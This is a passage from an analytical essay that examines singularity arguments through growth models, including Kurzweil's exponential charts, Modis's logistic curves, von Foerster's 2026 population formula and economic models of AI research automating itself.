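| 17 | 131,072 | – | 12.5% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | – | 100% |

On the ten-year chart, the line stays near the bottom until about year 7 and then rises steeply. On the twenty-year chart, the steep rise starts at about year 17. If both charts are 20 centimetres tall, the value in year 7 is 2.5 centimetres above the axis on the first and about a fortieth of a millimetre above it on the second. Yet the quantity doubled in year 7, just as it does every year. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the whole curve is a straight line.

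So the apparent bend always lies a few doublings before the right edge of the chart, and it moves whenever someone redraws the chart with newer data. Kurzweil himself saw the bend beginning in 2005, but in 2024 he wrote that people had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s.

This disposes of the idea that the curve itself contains a special moment. It does not refute the prediction that life will change abruptly. A steadily growing quantity can cross a threshold that matters, provided that something outside the curve sets the threshold. Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads works in this way. The pads double every few days, and the owner of the lake goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 per cent of it. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The growth never changed, but the lake has a size, and the fish depended on open water.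 (The lake also stops the growth, which suits Kurzweil's purpose less well.)

Kurzweil also has real examples of steady growth with sudden effects. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and hardly anybody outside the field noticed. Everybody noticed a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. Computer chess is an even clearer case, because gradual improvement in the computers abruptly changed who won. Garry Kasparov was scornful of chess computers in 1992, and one beat him five years later.

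Anyone who argues from such a threshold has to show that it exists and roughly where it lies. Kurzweil's main candidate is human-level intelligence. He estimated in 2001 that the brain performs about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and reasoned that even a large error would move the date by only a few years because the growth is so fast. At one doubling a year, an estimate ten times too low would delay the date by a little over three years. This reasoning is fair for hardware, but he agreed that hardware is not enough and expected to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods.

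Kurzweil quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as musing that human brains may simply be "too weak to understand themselves", and Modis complains that this is hardly an endorsement. Hofstadter has also complained that Kurzweil's work mixes good ideas with rubbish so thoroughly that readers struggle to separate them. Kurzweil replied that the brain is a hierarchy of complex systems, but no more complex than people can already handle. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Neuroscientists do not have them, so Hofstadter's doubt has held up better than Kurzweil's prediction. This matters less for the Singularity than it might have, since engineers built GPT-4 and similar systems without a full account of the brain.

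### Will the curve level off?

Modis has a more ambitious objection, which is that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows the logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. For a ceiling M, the formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By the time it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15 per cent too high. Modis treats this as the latest plausible position for Kurzweil's "knee", which would leave about a sevenfold increase to come. From the histories of American oil production, microchips and world population, he concludes that the ceiling is at most fourteen times the level at the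 knee.

Kurzweil accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but he thinks the physical limits of computation are too remote for people to approach this century. He argues that when one technology saturates, another takes over. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves can form one large S-curve, which also saturates. This is a good reply in principle, because a new technology may add less growth than the one it replaces.

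Modis's forecasts have proved inaccurate, however. If the knee in computing was around 2005, as Kurzweil thought, Modis's numbers imply that computing power per dollar would never rise more than fourteenfold from its level then. By Kurzweil's count, it has risen 11,200-fold. Modis cannot easily reply that the knee was elsewhere, because he has shown that an exponential curve has no knee. He also expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of Americans and to stall for about a decade at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and Europe.

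The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. In Modis's chapter, a logistic curve fitted to world population in the twentieth century flattens out within the twenty-first, while another, fitted to two thousand years of data, rises to 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700. Modis is right that growth will level off, but it could do so before or after machines cross a threshold that matters.

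### Milestones that lead up to the present

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration across all of history is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows the age of each milestone and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line. Critics suspected that he had chosen events to fit. In *The Six Epochs*, he answers them with a second chart that combines fifteen lists by different people and institutions, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points on this chart form a thicker line with the same direction.

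Modis, who collected the fifteen lists, writes that only twelve were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he added the dates himself. A further list was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class.

Even honest and independent lists have a deeper problem. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, pointed out that a chart of this kind always places the singularity at the time the chart is drawn. Modis grouped the events on the lists into 28 milestones, and those from the last few thousand years show how this happens.

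| Milestone | Years to the next one | As a share of the time left until 2000 | As a share of the time left until 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Printing press | 316 | 59% | 93% |
| Steam engine | 123 | 55% | – |
| Modern physics | 50 | 50% | – |
| DNA, transistor | 45 | 90% | – |

Each gap between milestones takes up roughly half or more of the time remaining before the chart ends, so the milestones crowd together towards the end. A historian in 1800 with the same list would have seen them crowding towards 1800. Kurzweil used fifteen lists, which corrects for one person's odd choices, but all fifteen compilers were looking back from about the same time. Modis raises a similar doubt about his own data. People remember fewer events the further back they look, and he thinks this alone could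 produce the pattern. When somebody told him to add Facebook to the list, he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years.

Fading memory can explain the shape of the chart, but the acceleration could still be real. Life did spend a very long time as single cells, and farming is much older than the steam engine. Kurzweil also based his 2045 date on the cost of computing rather than on this chart, and measuring that cost doesn't require deciding what counts as a milestone.

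Kurzweil's chart does not show the exponential growth he claims for it. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade for the past thousand years, it would have been about 10^30 times slower at the start, and the line would be far from straight. A straight line on this chart fits a formula that becomes infinite at a definite date.

In 2012 Modis calculated that an exponential trend from one milestone to the next required new ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. A logistic trend, in which change had already peaked in the 1990s, put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update about twenty years after his first study, Modis reported that none of the three milestones the exponential trend required by 2018 had appeared. Kurzweil's doubling every decade also fails, because starting from the 45 years between the last two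 milestones on the list, it implies about five more between 1995 and 2020.

This is the most direct test of the wider law, and the law fails it if Modis is a reliable judge of milestones. He saw no obvious candidate in 2012, the year AlexNet, an image-recognition program, set off the modern boom in neural networks. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. If the AI milestone belongs to the early 2020s, it arrived about ten years earlier than his logistic curve predicted and more than ten years later than the exponential curve predicted.

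Modis still thinks the pace of change is near its peak. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) supports this with an analogy from thermodynamics, in which complexity rises as a system becomes disordered, peaks halfway and then declines. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) states the principle for closed systems. Human society is not a closed system, since it runs on energy from outside, so the analogy adds little to the evidence from the milestones.

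Chaisson, as Eden reported, accepts the acceleration but sees nothing special in the next step. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, bases this view on energy flows, measured in ergs per second per gram: about 0.1 for our galaxy, about 10,000 for plants, up to 100,000 for mammals and birds, and about 3 million for modern society. Kurzweil agrees that the Singularity is the next step in a series, so they differ mainly over how much this step matters. Chaisson's measure cannot settle that because it does not track intelligence. It gives a jet aircraft about 30 million, some 300 times the figure for a bird.

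### An end-times story?

Other critics object mainly to the kind of story Kurzweil tells with the curve. The philosopher John Gray sees a resemblance to apocalyptic myths, in which a world-transforming event is about to interrupt history. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, details the resemblance in *Apocalyptic AI*. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers were dissatisfied with the present world, expected a new one, and thought people would receive purified bodies to live in it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asks whether the hope of surviving death as software is science or faith.

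In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil promises that "our mortality will be in our own hands" and that intelligence will eventually saturate the universe, which he calls the universe's destiny. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reads the law of accelerating returns as a claim that the Singularity is inevitable as well as likely. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* objects that such a confident story of progress lacks any sense of the tragic, after a century that included Auschwitz and Hiroshima. That is a little harsh, since Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the Singularity will also amplify people's destructive inclinations, and in 2024 that human survival is in question if people fail to meet the challenges. But the possibility of failure is inconsistent with calling the good outcome a destiny.

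A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis, but radiation that astronomers detected in the 1960s supported it. The Singularity's resemblance to religion does offer another explanation for its appeal. If people would find the promise of an end to death attractive on almost any evidence, the number of believers is poor evidence that it is true. It also helps to judge the parts of Kurzweil's account separately. No chart of computing costs could support a claim about the destiny of the universe, but his forecast for 2029 is an ordinary prediction. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that they defined themselves and that Kurzweil describes as much stricter than other versions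 of the Turing test.

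## Do growth records point to a date when growth becomes infinite?

Kurzweil's exponential curve never becomes infinite, but the straight line on his milestone chart fits a formula that does. People have fitted formulas of the same kind to records of world population and economic output. In the most famous one, world population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day, so the forecast failed. But the formula had tracked the real population fairly well for three decades after its publication, and later researchers have fitted similar ones that become infinite around the middle of this century.

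### The growth equation

Most of these formulas are solutions of one equation:

dx/dt = c·x^k

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and c and k are constants. Dividing dx/dt by x gives the percentage growth rate, c·x^(k − 1). If k is below 1, this rate falls as x gets bigger. If k is 1, the rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the rate rises as x gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic.

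Suppose x starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. After four years, x is 4 if k is 0.5, about 7.4 if k is 1, and infinite if k is 1.5. With k at 1.5, x takes two years to grow from 1 to 4, one year to grow from 4 to 16, six more months to reach 64 and three more to reach 256. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, and 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, so infinitely many quadruplings fit into four years.

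The date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value is its finite-time singularity. For any k above 1 and a starting size x₀, it comes after a time of

1 / ((k − 1)·c·x₀^(k − 1))

In the example, growth becomes infinite after 4 years if k is 1.5, after 20 years if k is 1.1, and after 200 years if k is 1.01. If k is 1, growth never becomes infinite. A small error in k can therefore change the date by a large amount.

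A quantity can grow at a rising percentage rate without ever becoming infinite. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, describes a case in which the percentage rate rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the quantity. The quantity then follows a double exponential, the form Kurzweil fitted to computing, which is finite at every date. The argument for a finite-time singularity therefore depends on how strongly the growth rate rises with size.

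### Why might k be above 1?

The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population contains more potential inventors, so it produces more ideas, and everybody can benefit from each one, as any number of farmers can copy a plough. Before the industrial era, better technology mostly fed more people and did little to make the average person richer, so new ideas increased the population, which then produced more ideas. In the simplest version of the model, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes k equal to 2.

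Kremer found roughly this relationship in estimates of world population going back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If the theory is right, the regions with the most people should have developed the most technology by about 1500. Eurasia and Africa together were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This order fits the theory, but these are only four cases, and the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

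### The formula for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made a similar argument three decades earlier in *Doomsday* (1960). In most species, individuals compete more as their numbers rise, so fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply for a while and then their numbers level off. But humans can communicate and form coalitions. *Doomsday* suggested that a large enough coalition behaves like a single player in a game against nature, and that more people might make it a better player.

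They tested this on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a k of about 2, the same as in Kremer's simplest model. The formula missed the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way. KOSMO's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) relates that von Foerster picked a Friday the thirteenth within that range because it was also his birthday, though 2026.87 does fall in the middle of November.

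| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

So for about thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. Demographers had called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), points out that its formula did better than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. *Science* published his essay on the paper in October 2026.

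Sources disagree about when the trend ended. SciTechDaily says that the population began to fall below the formula's figure around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still above it in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s. Growth rates explain most of the disagreement. The formula requires the population to grow by about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and 2 per cent in 1977. The real rate peaked at just over 2 per cent in 1963, according to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), and by 1977 it was below 2 per cent and falling. From the late 1970s the population grew more slowly than the formula required, but it was already above the formula's figure and took about fifteen years to fall below it.

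The acceleration stopped within a few years of the paper's publication, but this did not show in the totals for three decades. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the change in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Growth had sped up mainly because fewer people, and above all fewer children, were dying. Once child mortality was low, it couldn't fall much further. Meanwhile people began to want fewer children, and in surveys almost everywhere they now say they want about two. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) adds women's education, better contraception and the cost of raising children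 in cities.

Biology would have stopped the trend before 2026 anyway. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from the end of 2022. For the day before the population becomes infinite, it gives about 62 trillion people, or roughly two square metres of land each.

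Von Foerster and colleagues knew that the trend could not continue until the population became infinite. They wrote that future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and they used the threat to argue for birth control. They wanted a mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to roughly halve the birth rate. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, although nobody built a worldwide control mechanism.

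### Later fits

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted records of population and economic output. Both were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because estimates of early output depend heavily on estimates of population, as most people lived near subsistence until about 1800.

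Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970 by their account. Their interpretation was that friction and the finite size of the system had rounded off the singularity. The peak came about 80 years before their predicted date, or some 4 per cent of the period they studied, and they concluded that the world had probably begun the transition to a new regime. Their theory is hard to test because they count slower growth in its favour, when faster growth would also have supported it.

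Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that the population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 3,000 years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700. A hyperbola fitted to the period from 1700 to 2000 becomes infinite in 2030, close to the date that von Foerster's formula gave in 1960. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits recent figures with a modified curve that ends in a population peak instead of an infinity. On this evidence, von Foerster's formula describes about three centuries of growth rather than two thousand years.

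*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using estimates that span many thousands of years. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In the model, output starting from its 2019 level almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

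Roodman calls this result implausible but does not think it discredits his approach. He acknowledges that a model with more variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. When he allows growth to affect the supply of natural resources, the infinities disappear and an explosion can lead to a collapse. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his essay for general readers, he concludes that the future will more likely mix the tendencies toward explosion and collapse than follow either alone. His model is therefore better evidence of long-run instability in the world economy than of any event in 2047.

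Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto tried to explain such curves as the result of new things arising from combinations of old ones in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025). Ten components can be combined in 1,023 ways and twenty in more than a million, so a growing stock of components can produce new things ever faster. They applied versions of this model to population, output, American patents and two lists of milestones. In these models, the rate at which milestones appear becomes infinite in 2029 for one list and 2027 for the other, but such lists tend to include more milestones from the years shortly before they were compiled.

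Their population model shows that a good fit proves little about causes. They assume that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, since reproduction takes two. This gives a k of 2, as Kremer's theory does, but for a different and less believable reason, because a woman does not have more children when the number of men in the world doubles.

Patents are the closest thing to a direct record of technology in their data, and they show no finite-time singularity. The number of patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since then. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention because they also depend on laws and fees, but they don't support the idea that technology itself has been growing hyperbolically.

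### Can the records support a date?

Ancient population figures are very uncertain because historians have to estimate them from scattered evidence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such estimates are too unreliable to establish a smooth acceleration over thousands of years. Much of the apparent pattern comes from the burst of growth around the Industrial Revolution, and the records could just as well reflect a few separate jumps. The late date Yakovenko gives for the start of hyperbolic growth fits this criticism.

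Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes economic history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last. It estimates that the world economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. The two transitions sped up growth about 250 times and 60 times, so another of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. That would be a drastic discontinuity, but the economy would not become infinite at any date. Two transitions are also very little evidence for predicting the size of a third, let alone its date.

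The result also depends on the period and the exponent chosen. Birchenall notes that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Later studies put the exponent in von Foerster's formula between 0.7 and 1, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that an exponent of 1.17 with doomsday around 2100 also fits the record reasonably well.

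Von Foerster and colleagues thought that their date was becoming more reliable. They calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues cite the figures for Charlemagne and Napoleon to show that the date is unstable, but they mistake these margins of error for the number of years each ruler would have expected to wait. The original claim is still weaker than it sounds. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before the supposed doomsday and Elizabeth about 430, so the margin was about a quarter of the time remaining for both, and noticeably smaller only for Napoleon.

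Bellina and colleagues also object that the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. People, patents and inventions arrive one at a time, and a model that moves forward in steps never becomes infinite. But it can still grow very fast. If x in the earlier example, with k at 1.5, grows only once a year, it reaches about 8.8 after four years, about 4,100 after eight and about 25 million after ten. The objection therefore defeats the claim that growth will literally become infinite, but it doesn't show that growth will be slow.

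### Is economic growth speeding up now?

A hyperbolic economy should grow at a higher percentage rate as it gets larger, but growth in the richest economies has not sped up in this way for more than a century. Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation. In the most plausible models, new ideas become harder to find, so even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth speeds up only if more output also leads to more people.

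That link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson's explanation therefore makes Kremer's account of the past consistent with the steady growth since 1880. It also implies that growth would accelerate again only if extra output once more produced extra minds, perhaps artificial ones.

William Nordhaus looked for more recent signs of acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). By "singularity" he meant a sharp and continuing rise in economic growth, whether or not growth ever became infinite. He reasoned that rapid progress in computing can transform the whole economy only if computing can replace other goods and workers. If people spend a smaller share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, even rapid progress adds little to overall growth. Progress also adds little if firms still need as many workers.

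Nordhaus tested whether spending was shifting towards information goods, whether productivity was growing faster, and whether capital, such as machines and software, was earning a rising share of income. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in all capital had both risen, but too slowly to suggest an early singularity. According to Kendiukhov's summary, the results tend to show that the singularity is not near.

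The economic historian Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that US growth has slowed because electricity, running water, the car and other inventions transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970, and such changes can happen only once. He estimates that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014.

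Gordon's figures are evidence against unbroken economic acceleration, at least in the United States, which has much of the most advanced technology. His argument that the slowdown will last is less secure, because it depends on future inventions mattering less than past ones. Gordon and Nordhaus both wrote before the AI systems of the 2020s, so their evidence cannot show how those systems will affect growth.

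### What does an infinite value mean?

The world can't contain infinitely many people or produce infinite output, so any formula that predicts either must fail before the date when it becomes infinite. Sometimes the formula's derivation shows where it stops being reliable. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) obtains von Foerster's hyperbola by simplifying a more general equation. The simplification is valid only while the population is small on the model's scale, so it breaks down as the hyperbola approaches infinity. But the more general equation also becomes infinite, at an earlier finite date.

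Some researchers treat the date when a formula gives infinite growth as a forecast that the pattern of growth will change. Johansen and Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, write that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Kendiukhov agrees that a formula may predict when growth will change even though nothing becomes infinite. Some writers on Big History, which studies the past from the Big Bang onwards, expect a technological or evolutionary transition around that date.

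Others, like von Foerster and colleagues, take the infinity as a sign that growth must slow down. Bellina and colleagues reply that nobody can use the date to predict when the slowdown will come, because the models leave out limited resources and everything else that might cause one. They also warn against being impressed by coincidences, such as the closeness of the 2008 financial crisis to 2005, the year in which one formula for output per person became infinite.

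The population record supports those who expected a slowdown, but it also supports the criticism of the date. Growth began to slow more than sixty years before the predicted doomsday, for reasons unrelated to the approach of an infinite value. One could still call this a change of regime, but then the term covers both a population whose growth stops accelerating and an economy transformed by superintelligent machines. A forecast of a regime change would be correct in either case, so it is not evidence that machines will transform the economy.

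Ediev thinks the formula may nevertheless have captured something real, since larger populations probably produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive. If so, the useful question is whether that feedback still operates and what could interrupt it. Birchenall extends his warning about population forecasts to AI. He thinks present rates of progress may be real and important without making endlessly accelerating growth inevitable.

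## Would AI that improves AI cause a sudden jump?

AI systems that could do AI research would restore the loop that once sped up economic growth, in which more output led to more ideas and more ideas led to more output. They could also multiply much faster than people. I. J. Good thought this loop would lead to runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he left open whether the gains from one machine to the next would grow or shrink. Philosophers and economists have since worked out the conditions under which the gains would grow, and a few have tried to measure whether those conditions hold.

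### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument step by step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
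2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

For the first step, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who use foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second step depends on how people build AI. A more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the brain, so copying brains would not lead directly to AI+. But engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers thinks some method that can be improved in this way will be available.

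The third step assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. If it is also at least 10 per cent better at designing intelligent systems, it can build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 49 such increases, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. Chalmers describes the thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and agrees that diminishing returns might make it false.

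His main reason for believing it is that small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak support, because Turing did not design anything more intelligent than himself, and he built on many other people's work.

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. A series that rises by 10 per cent at each step on one scale rises by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale, where the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits ordinary judgements about who is much more intelligent than whom. He also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence, only one ability, such as programming, that helps build systems with more of that ability, and other abilities that rise with it. An explosion in programming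 ability would matter much less if the ability to do science or settle wars did not rise too.

Even if every step is right, the change need not be sudden. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. To get a faster change, he adds that machine researchers will run on much faster hardware than brains. He quotes a 1996 version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, and chip factories would have to speed up as well as the designers.

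### From Bostrom's ratio to a number

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is hyperbolic, and if it rises, growth is slower than exponential.

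According to AI Impacts, Bostrom distinguished between a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. One reason he expected AI to be easy to improve was that a machine that could read well could quickly absorb everything people have written.

Recalcitrance includes whatever makes improvement hard, so the ratio is close to a definition and gives a prediction only when someone measures it. Economists measure it by estimating how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the computing power.

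Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on those chips. Suppose also that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, later doublings take the following times in months.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
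|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |

In the top row, efficiency would become infinite after about three and a half years unless something stopped it. In the bottom row, AI does all the research, but progress still slows down. Full automation therefore causes an explosion only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.

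### Thorstad and diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He offers five reasons for doubt:

- Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
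- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A process with several essential parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows.
- Growth runs into physical limits.
- Intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power that goes into it.

He also answers Bostrom's point about reading. Humanity as a whole already has everything it has written, and this has not made it superintelligent.

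His best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument, one leading estimate is that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept doubling chip capacity every two years only by hiring far more researchers.

This shows diminishing returns, but it does not show that a self-improving system would slow down. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, runaway growth would have needed only one doubling of capacity for each doubling of effort. Research can therefore get much harder while a self-improving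 loop still accelerates.

Thorstad does not treat diminishing returns as decisive, and his point about bottlenecks may be a stronger objection to a sudden jump. If AI did 90 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would still take a tenth of its usual time, however clever the AI was. His point about the burden of proof depends on whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies. Very few of them grew explosively for long, but none could do its own research.

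In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad said that the singularity hypothesis rests on "implausible" growth assumptions. In the published 2024 article, he calls them "undersupported", a more cautious claim that is easier to defend. Someone could accept it and still think an intelligence explosion quite possible.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

In 2025, the Oxford research organization Forethought published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation by Davidson and Thomas Houlden of what would happen once AI did all AI research. They guessed that each doubling of research effort would at first give about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it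 would compress more than ten years into that time. Progress would clearly slow at the low end of the efficiency range and rapidly explode at the high end. Several other inputs were also informed guesses, so the percentages mostly summarize Davidson and Houlden's judgement.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough. They call AI progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up even without more people, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. In their model, progress in AI capabilities is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is above 1:

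- **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **The effect of AI capabilities on research effort.** There is hardly any direct evidence for this number.
- **The effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities.** They set this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many tests. At this value, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

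The second number would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

To see whether the gain from AI reaches the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The gain would have had to be about tenfold to reach it.

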